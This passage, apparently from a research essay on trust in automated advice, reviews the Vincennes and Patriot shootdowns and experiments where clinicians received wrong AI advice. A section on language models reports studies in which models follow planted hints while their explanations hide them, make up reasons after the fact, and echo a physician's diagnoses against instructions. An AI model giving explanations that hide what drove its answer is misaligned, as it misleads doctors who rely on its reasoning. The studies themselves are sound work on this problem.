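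*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on the equipment. Aegis displayed an aircraft's altitude as a number but did not show whether it was rising or falling. To tell, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for a rate-of-change indicator.

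The system may also have changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 without alerting the crew, then given 4474 to an American naval aircraft that was about to land on a carrier. Anyone who called up 4474 would then have seen accurate data for the naval aircraft, not the airliner. The inquiry's timeline partly fits this account. It shows that an operator called up 4474 for five seconds, when that aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 that the crew later reported for the airliner. But its altitude was 11,900 feet, so this reading alone can't explain the figure of 7,800 feet.

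The inquiry itself recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large display and making the IFF equipment follow the selected aircraft. The radar data was right, but the system made it hard to use, so "the machine was right" is too generous a description of the system as a whole.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft was coming from a military airfield and ignoring warnings. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The inquiry found that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis. Crowe's argument has some force, because the aircraft was close enough to attack even if it was climbing. But the inquiry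 called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, and Rogers was weighing a false altitude when he turned the firing key.

### Patriot and the Tornado

Fifteen years later, in the Iraq War, American Patriot crews had the opposite problem, a machine that was wrong. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its main task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

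On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They queried the target's IFF and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains why Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The system identified missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its designers had set broad criteria to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. A second, unencrypted IFF mode could have helped,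 but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it.

A faithful explanation would have given the crew three accurate reasons to shoot down a friendly aircraft: it was descending towards them, matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile and did not answer IFF. Someone reviewing the criteria before the war might have seen that they were too broad for the weapons Iraq was known to have, as the British board of inquiry did afterwards.

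The crew lacked a second source of information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller view of the air traffic would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the system would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, without focusing on how to recognise false alarms.

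Accounts differ on how the missile was launched. Breaking Defense writes that Patriot batteries at the time operated in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile.

### The F/A-18 and the limits of a second look

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army tried to give its people more control after the Tornado was lost. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, had warned against using automatic mode as early as 1992.

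The safeguard failed within weeks. Radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, where a ready launcher would fire at once. One did, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The standby rule required human approval, which the officer gave without realising it. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had acted as the Army had trained them to.

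A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, studied both losses. It found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

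A very rare error can still make an alarm untrustworthy. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, which is about one for every 20,000 sorties but also 2 of the 11 engagements Hawley counts. An operator who knew only that the system almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile would have trusted its alarms too much, because aircraft far outnumbered missiles.

The task force did not regard Patriot as a failure, judging eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. It also blamed IFF, which had performed badly in many exercises, and weak links between air-defence systems, and wrote that a battery "can be very much alone". It recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", so the training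 matters as much as the control.

### Evidence, time and expectation

In all three cases, people had to interpret a missing signal. Petrov's radar operators saw nothing, which became strong evidence of a false alarm because real missiles would have appeared on their screens. Rogers counted Flight 655's failure to answer his ship's warnings against it. But the airliner's pilots were busy with their climb and probably not listening to the emergency frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. The Tornado's missing IFF reply was also ambiguous, since neither an enemy missile nor an aircraft with a broken transponder would reply. A missing signal is useful only if it would almost certainly have been there otherwise, and neither the Vincennes crew nor the Patriot crew could easily judge that in the time available.

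More time would probably have saved the Tornado. It is less clear that it would have saved Flight 655, because the adviser needed only a glance to see that the aircraft was climbing, and he didn't look because he had no doubt. Petrov had minutes rather than seconds, and if he had dismissed a real attack, radar would have detected the missiles while his superiors could still respond. Rogers and the Patriot crew had very little time to change their minds after firing.

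Expectations helped Petrov recognise a false alarm but misled the other two crews. Petrov expected an American attack to be enormous, so he doubted a warning of only five missiles. The crew of the *Vincennes* expected an Iranian attack and mistook an airliner for one, while the Patriot crew had trained to recognise missiles but not false alarms. Operators should not simply trust their instincts as Petrov did, because the same instinct would have led him to dismiss a real attack if the United States had planned to open a war with five missiles.

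## Clinicians given wrong advice by diagnostic software

Medical researchers can test by experiment whether an explanation changes decisions, whereas nobody can rerun the attack on Flight 655 with a better display. They write descriptions of patients, attach wrong advice to some of them, and show an explanation to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. If the two halves do equally well, the explanation probably made little difference.

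### Biased advice about failing lungs

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published a large experiment of this kind in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. In an online survey, each read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't get enough oxygen into the blood. The descriptions included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) were present. Random yes-or-no guesses would have been right about half the time.

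The clinicians judged two patients alone, which set the baseline, and six with advice from an AI that scored each condition from 0 to 100. For the ninth patient, an imaginary colleague gave the advice. The researchers had deliberately biased three of the six sets of AI advice. For example, one model gave high pneumonia scores to patients aged 80 or over, and another gave high heart-failure scores to patients with obesity. Whenever a score reached 50, about half the clinicians (226) also saw a *heat map*, a layer of colour over the X-ray that marks the areas with the most influence on the score.

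The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes two of these maps. The accurate model's map for a patient with pneumonia showed colour over one lung, while the biased model's map for a patient without pneumonia showed colour on the bones. The researchers had trained the biased model to predict age and then presented its output as a pneumonia score, so it responded to signs of age such as low bone density. Its map was faithful in that it marked what the model had used.

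| Advice | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | |
| Accurate AI, scores only | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Accurate AI with heat maps | 77.5% | +4.4 |
| Biased AI, scores only | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with heat maps | about 64% | −9.1 |

The heat maps restored only about 2 of the 11 percentage points of diagnostic accuracy lost to the biased advice, and an outside physician quoted in The Hospitalist notes that this improvement was not statistically significant. The clinicians' main error was diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* reports that clinicians chose the correct treatment 70.3 percent of the time without AI and 55.1 percent of the time with biased advice, whether or not they saw heat maps.

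### Why a heat map in the wrong place gave so little warning

The researchers had deliberately made the maps obviously wrong. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly and stop relying on it.

To use the map of the bones correctly, a clinician had to see that the colour lay outside the lungs, infer that the model was measuring something other than pneumonia, and discard its score. Age did not appear anywhere on the map. Jabbour's explanation, in the University of Michigan account, is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The participants also included no radiologists, who are more used to reading chest X-rays. The experiment did not establish which of these steps participants failed at.

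A clinician who managed every step would still not have known whether the patient had pneumonia. Some people over 80 have it, so a model based only on age will sometimes be right. The map gave her a reason to ignore the score, much as Petrov's distrust of a new system gave him a reason to doubt any alarm. To reject the diagnosis itself, she needed an independent check, which she could make using the symptoms, laboratory results and X-ray.

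A heat map can highlight a relevant area and still fail to help clinicians reject wrong advice. Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, asked medical geneticists to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. For one photograph of a person with Kabuki syndrome, the AI gave a different syndrome a probability of 89.5 percent. Its heat map highlighted the eyebrows, which can have a characteristic look in Kabuki syndrome. Accuracy on this photograph fell more among the geneticists who saw the map than among those who saw only the AI's probabilities.

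That is a single image, and the study was small, with 31 geneticists, 18 photographs and only 13 participants in the group with explanations. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 21 percentage points in both groups. Confidence fell slightly more in the group with explanations, which might mean the maps raised useful doubts. But individual results varied too much to establish this, or to rule out that explanations moderately improved accuracy.

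Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed participants the AI's heat map before its diagnosis to separate the effects of the two. The participants, 94 radiographers and radiography students, looked for fractures and other problems in X-rays of arms and hands. When the AI was right, average accuracy stayed at 49.2 percent after the heat map and rose to 62.6 percent after the diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3 to 58.8 percent after the heat map and to 57.5 percent after the diagnosis.

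Participants seem to have followed the diagnosis and got little from the map, but the numbers are too imprecise to be strong evidence. Each participant saw only three of the 21 examinations, and the final figure for wrong advice is based on 92 decisions. More than two-fifths of the participants took the test on a phone. The AI was also right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, so few hospitals would want to use it.

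### Whether experience protects a radiologist

Radiologists should be better able to notice a wrong suggestion about an image. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong.

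| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test with only correct advice would have shown little effect of experience. Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, though even the very experienced radiologists then gave the wrong category more often than the right one. The exact percentages are uncertain because the three groups had only 27 people in total. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes simulated reading experiments as sources of hypotheses to test further.

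A second mammography experiment had more participants and included explanations. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) asked 92 radiologists to rate both breasts in 15 cases, with wrong AI suggestions for 8 of the 30 breasts. The radiologists were right 78 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 28 percent when it was wrong. Everyone saw the same wrong suggestions on the same images, so some of this gap may be because those images were harder.

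Neither heat maps nor a chart of the features behind each suggestion made a significant difference to the radiologists' errors. The radiologists opened the maps in 83 percent of the cases where they could, so they had not simply overlooked them. They looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9 percent. A senior radiologist, rather than software, had drawn the maps and scored the features by hand. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to plausible explanations, and the maps could not have revealed a real model's mistakes.

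Unlike Dratsch and colleagues, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant effect of experience. More than half of their participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so the sample may have included too few specialists to detect one. The study also suggests that telling clinicians to disagree with the AI more often would not help, because these radiologists were wrong 70 percent of the time when they departed from its suggestion.

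### Lists of reasons for the wrong drug

Software that works from medical records has no image to highlight, so it often lists the facts that most affected its advice, like the six drugs displayed for Caruana's cancer patient. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested such lists on 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, who chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient, and a clinician scored 1 for the best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

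One recommendation in three was wrong. For example, the simulated system recommended venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, although guidelines favour other drugs for such patients. The recommendations came with no explanation, an empty explanation that the system used the patient's diagnosis codes, a list of four facts from the patient's history, or relevant prescribing rules written by specialists.

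| What the clinician saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong recommendation, empty explanation | 0.311 |
| Wrong recommendation, list of four facts | 0.262 |
| Wrong recommendation, prescribing rules | 0.327 |

Clinicians who saw a wrong recommendation with the list of facts did significantly worse than clinicians who had no recommendation, but not significantly worse than those who saw the same wrong recommendation without an explanation. This suggests that the lists failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice, but it doesn't show whether the lists made their decisions worse. They may have done so if they left out the fact that counted against the drug, as the pneumonia display would have left out asthma. The prescribing rules did include reasons to avoid particular drugs, and clinicians who saw them had the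 best score of the four groups with wrong advice, though this difference could also be chance.

The same clinicians benefited little from correct advice. They scored 0.357 without the simulated system and 0.356 with it. The system would have scored 0.667 by itself, so most of the gap came from clinicians rejecting good recommendations. Those who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those with no familiarity.

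An explanation can also be faulty while the advice is sound. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) attached faulty explanations to unaltered advice. The system it tested recommends insulin doses for hospital patients and lists the facts behind each dose, such as recent blood sugar readings. In the main experiment, eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the system's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw its explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

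For ten further cases, the researchers shuffled the facts and their supposed effects on the dose without telling the clinicians. Experts confirmed that the resulting combinations made no medical sense. The system's benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, most of all for the four junior clinicians.

This is the most direct test of bad explanations among these studies, but eight people and ten cases are too few to establish how large the effect is. The result is also hard to interpret because the researchers combined the accuracy of the dose and the clinician's confidence into one benefit score, so a lower score need not mean that anyone chose a worse dose. The score could fall because a junior doctor believed a nonsense explanation and moved away from a good dose, or because a careful doctor recognised it as nonsense and reasonably became less confident in the system.

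In the main insulin experiment, average confidence on a ten-point scale rose from 7.2 to 7.8 with the recommended dose and to 8.5 with the explanation. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) also reports a rise in confidence among clinicians estimating how far along a pregnancy was, although explanations did not significantly change how much they relied on the model or how much they said they trusted it. Their confidence may have risen simply because they were doing the task for the third time. If explanations do raise confidence without improving decisions, a doctor has less reason to order another test when the advice is wrong.

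### Counting the errors that clinicians caught

Most of these studies give separate results for right and wrong advice, but not for clinicians who would have been right without help and those who would have been wrong, so we can't calculate how often clinicians adopted right advice or resisted wrong advice. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024), a German-led study, separates these groups. Clinicians diagnosed images of skin lesions without help, then with an AI's advice, then with the advice and an explanation. For 109 clinicians, the AI's advice raised average accuracy from 66.2 to 72.3 percent. The explanation added no significant further improvement.

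Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), replying to critics of that study, published the counts for the stage with explanations:

| Who was right before the advice | Cases | Clinician right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 853 | 795 |
| Only the AI | 359 | 199 |
| Only the clinician | 146 | 82 |
| Neither | 150 | 19 |
| Total | 1,508 | 1,095 |

With explanations, clinicians accepted the AI's correct diagnosis in 199 of 359 cases (55 percent) and rejected it in the other 160. Without explanations, they had accepted it in 189, so the explanations led them to accept ten more. In the 146 cases where they had been right and the AI wrong, clinicians resisted the wrong advice in 82 (56 percent) and gave up a correct diagnosis in 64. The AI alone would have been right in 1,212 cases, 117 more than the clinicians with its help.

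The clinicians saw each lesion again after at least two weeks, and some of these changes are probably ordinary inconsistency. That would help explain why their resistance was much lower than the 85 to 91 percent that Campagner and colleagues calculated for clinicians in other studies. It may also partly explain why the 15 best clinicians' errors rose from 26 to 38 in 205 cases. A group selected for high scores usually does somewhat worse when tested again, with or without an AI.

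Newer evidence is a little more favourable to explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy when they saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7 percent when they also saw an explanation, a statistically significant gain. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. This is good evidence that explanations can raise average accuracy, but not that they help people catch the AI's errors.

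A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), rated only eight studies, about 16 percent of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight tested 35 neurosurgeons on brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent when they worked alone, 87.7 percent when they saw the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw a heat map. The additional gain with the heat map was not statistically significant.

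### When all the advice is correct

The strongest case for explanations in these studies concerns people working outside their speciality. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 223 physicians chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. About half the physicians were radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. On some X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. The arrows raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. The radiologists' gain of 3.4 points was not statistically significant, perhaps because they had little room to improve.

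This result is useful for hospitals because emergency doctors often read X-rays at night or in rural areas when no radiologist is available. If the advice is almost always right, arrows that help these doctors recognise what they are looking at could benefit many patients.

But every suggestion in the experiment was correct, and the researchers counted a physician as accurate if she agreed with it. Someone who clicked "agree" without opening a single X-ray would have scored 100 percent. In the formula from the first section, *H* is zero when the AI is never wrong, so the term for resistance, *H·r*, disappears:

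**Team accuracy = B + A·u**

Because all the advice was correct, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise this score. An arrow that helps a doctor see a collapsed lung would raise it, but so would an arrow that merely looks convincing. Researchers could distinguish the two effects only by also giving wrong advice. The researchers used only correct advice in order to test an ideal situation, and they warn that their participants would probably have followed wrong advice too. Physicians often followed wrong advice in the researchers' previous study, which used the same X-rays.

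### Vignettes and artificial error rates

Researchers have to include many wrong suggestions to learn anything from a short experiment. Half of the AI advice in Jabbour's study came from biased models, and in the other experiments with wrong advice the share was usually between a quarter and two-fifths. We can adjust for this with some arithmetic. With heat maps, clinicians gained 4.4 points from accurate advice and lost 9.1 from biased advice. If *p* is the share of cases with biased advice, the gains and losses cancel when:

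**4.4 × (1 − p) = 9.1 × p**

This gives a *p* of about 0.33, or about 0.20 without heat maps. Below those shares, clinicians would on average have done better with the AI than without it, assuming they responded to each kind of advice in the same way.

However, a model that treats old age as a sign of pneumonia could give biased advice about nearly every patient over 80 and hardly anyone else. A hospital's overall accuracy could rise while its oldest patients got worse diagnoses. The hospital would have to measure results for each age group separately to find this out.

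People may also behave differently when errors are rare. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues limited the number of wrong suggestions because they feared that radiologists would otherwise stop trusting the AI. Users of an AI that is wrong once in a hundred cases have much less reason to be suspicious, so they might catch a smaller share of its errors than the participants in these experiments did.

Written cases also differ from real patients in other ways, some of which may make clinicians look worse. Participants may have been more willing to go along with the advice because a careless answer would harm no patient. The geneticists also had to choose a syndrome even when they would normally have sought more information, whereas a doctor on a ward can order another test or ask a colleague. Some researchers have tried to make their studies more realistic. In *Eye tracking insights into physician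 behaviour* (2024), a study of safe and unsafe AI advice in intensive care, physicians examined a mannequin and reviewed its records while an experimenter playing the nurse asked them what to prescribe for the next hour.

Trials with real patients show that AI advice can do a lot of good. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method of two readings, and their reading workload was 44 percent lower. The trial compared two ways of running a screening programme, so its results do not show how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes or whether an explanation helped them.

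Clinicians also use AI for longer in real practice than in an online survey. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of unaided examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4 percent afterwards. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, the drop could have other causes. If the doctors' own skill did decline, they would have been less able to recognize the AI's mistakes, and no on-screen explanation could make up for that.

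## Physicians advised by language models

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can give a doctor advice in ordinary sentences, with reasons and a supporting guideline. This looks easier to use than a heat map, because the doctor doesn't have to work out what a patch of colour means. She can read the reasons, open the guideline and decide whether both fit her patient. In several recent experiments, researchers have tested how well physicians do this when the model is wrong.

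### Answers with cited sources

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions. CORA searches guidelines and a textbook, and searches again if the first results seem insufficient. A language model then receives the ten best passages, picks an answer and lists the passages it used. The physicians in the study saw the answer and those passages, but no written reasoning.

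The 46 participants worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physician first answered alone. She then saw CORA's answer and its passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and rated whether each passage supported that answer. Finally, she kept or changed her answer. The researchers told participants to rate the passages regardless of whether they agreed with CORA, but did not tell them that some of its answers were wrong.

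This produced 736 pairs of answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, and only one physician got worse. The published figures imply these counts:

| Who was right before the advice | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician | 48 | 31 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

Uptake of right advice was therefore 64.3 percent (110 of 171), and resistance to wrong advice was 64.6 percent (31 of 48). CORA alone would have been right 644 times, 36 more than the physicians were with its help. The physicians caught 31 of its errors but ended up wrong in 67 cases where it was right.

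Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought that a passage supported CORA's answer:

| Physician's rating of the passages | Uptake of right advice | Resistance to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None supports the answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 92% (23 of 25) |
| At least one supports it | 77% (93 of 121) | 35% (8 of 23) |

When a wrong answer seemed to have a source behind it, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. As an illustration, we can put these rates into the team accuracy formula with the 100 invented cases from the first section, where both are right in 60, only the AI in 20 and only the person in 10:

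**No supporting passage: 60 + 20 × 0.34 + 10 × 0.92 = 76.0**

**A supporting passage: 60 + 20 × 0.769 + 10 × 0.348 = 78.9**

The team gains about three points, while the number of AI errors it catches falls from 9.2 to 3.5. The real effect on accuracy could differ, because the illustration applies both pairs of rates to the same cases, and in the study they came from different questions.

A supporting passage was, on average, a good reason to trust CORA more. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9 percent of those where most of the three found a supporting passage, compared with 65.8 percent of the rest. But relying on the passages also meant that physicians were least likely to catch the errors that came with a convincing source.

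It is less certain that the citations caused this. Good and bad citations were not assigned at random, and physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician already inclined to change her mind may have been more likely to call a passage supportive. The resistance figures also come from only 48 decisions, so the true rate behind the 35 percent could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 53 percent. No group saw CORA's answers without passages, so the study can't show whether physicians resist wrong advice better without them.

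The study may also make citations look better than they would be in practice. The researchers used only questions for which CORA judged that it had found enough material, and these made up less than half of their question bank.

### Step-by-step reasons and lists of diagnoses

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) assigned explanations at random. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or more scans. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

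| Format | GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over the control group, in points | How often they gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 | 25% or 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 | 63% or 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30% |

Where the last column has two figures, the first is for cases where GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong but its explanation was correct, and the second is for cases where both were wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

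Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise its errors. The comparison with the list of five diagnoses supports this conclusion, but radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a single diagnosis and almost no explanation.

Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. But that comparison leaves out the cases where the formats differed most, and an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right still favoured the step-by-step group. So the reasoning probably helped, though more by leading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses than by helping them catch wrong ones.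 There is little evidence on wrong diagnoses, because GPT-4 made only four in the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step.

The poor result for the list of five is surprising because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so a radiologist is less likely to think of a sixth.

### Reasons that leave out what drove the answer

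MYCIN's explanations were records of how the program reached its diagnosis. A language model's step-by-step reasoning reads like the same kind of record, but the model generates it as text, just as it generates its answer, and nothing guarantees that the reasoning matches the computation behind the answer.

Fluent, assured language may make this worse by conveying more confidence than the advice deserves. Sánchez raises this concern but found no study that had tested it directly. Some related evidence comes from a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026). In that study, a language model's explanations made physicians agree with its diagnoses more often, even though the explanations contained errors.

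To test whether a model's stated reasons are faithful, researchers change something in the question and see whether the answer changes. They do this because reading the reasons more carefully will not reveal whether they are faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a checklist can verify what a model stated but not why it stated it.

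Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested the explanations of six models on 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and named the clinical facts or concepts it gave as its reasons. The researchers then removed these from the question one at a time and asked again. For a question about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini gave both the facial features and the heart defect as reasons. Removing the facial features didn't change its answer, but removing the heart defect did. Across all the models and questions, removing a stated reason changed the answer only 23.3 percent of the time.

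The other 77 percent of the reasons were not necessarily false. A doctor with four good reasons to diagnose pneumonia would not change her mind if she lost one of them. The test also counts any change of answer as a sign of faithfulness, even if the answer changed because the model was uncertain. That may be why reasons for wrong answers scored higher (39.8 percent) than reasons for correct ones (21.2 percent).

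*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar removal test on GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 exam questions. Removing one reasoning step from the question changed the answer about 10 percent of the time. The same caution applies to this result.

Another of their tests is more convincing because it added a cause instead of removing one. The researchers attached a hint to each question, naming a wrong option as correct. The models answered 86 to 92 percent of the questions correctly without hints. With hints, GPT-5 chose the wrong option 74 percent of the time, Claude 80 percent and Gemini 85 percent. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, but the other two models' almost never did. The researchers searched for mentions automatically and may have missed subtle ones. Still, a reader would usually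 have seen a medical argument for an answer that the model had taken from the hint.

Some models now write long working notes before they answer, and these notes are more revealing. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 such models whose weights anyone can download. A keyword search found that the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5 percent of their working notes but only 28.6 percent of their answers. A second measure, with another language model as the judge, gave rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent depending on the model. A doctor who reads only the answer would often miss the acknowledgement.

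These results extend earlier ones. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could steer a model's answers with features that its explanations left out. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found that models made up reasons after the fact even when nobody had planted anything in the question to steer the answer.

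A model's stated reason can be useful even if it isn't what led to the advice, because the doctor can check whether it is true of her patient. But she can't check an influence that the explanation leaves out. Suppose she types, "I think this is pneumonia. Do you agree?" The model may agree because of her remark and then cite findings from the X-ray as its reasons. She would take this for an independent second opinion, though it mostly repeats her own.

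### Physicians with AI and AI alone

That problem appeared in a trial meant to help physicians and AI work better together. The trial responded to *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), in which 50 American physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, and those with only conventional resources scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. One proposed explanation was that the physicians did not know how to question the model well.

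Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, therefore built a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working with a physician. The physician and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then compared the two analyses, showed where they differed and criticised each proposed diagnosis. Seventy American physicians tried it on the same kind of cases. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

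| Who made the diagnosis | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who gave their analysis first | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians and the AI, in both ways of working together, clearly did better than physicians with conventional resources. The physicians working with the AI did not outperform the AI alone, but the trial could not establish that they did worse. When physicians went first, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis.

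The AI had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but it did not reliably follow them. Everett and colleagues compared 58 analyses. The AI's own list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses for the same case 48 percent of the time when it had her answer from the start, but only 3 percent of the time when it did not have her answer. An AI that repeats a physician's diagnoses is less likely to correct them, and she may take its agreement as confirmation. She can avoid this by writing down her own diagnoses, then asking for the AI's analysis before she reveals them.

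*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of many such trials, also found that physicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer, more accurate models are harder for a physician working with AI to outperform. But scores on written cases aren't enough to decide who should have final authority.

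### Wrong advice and physicians trained to expect it

Training is the obvious remedy if physicians do badly because they don't understand these models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

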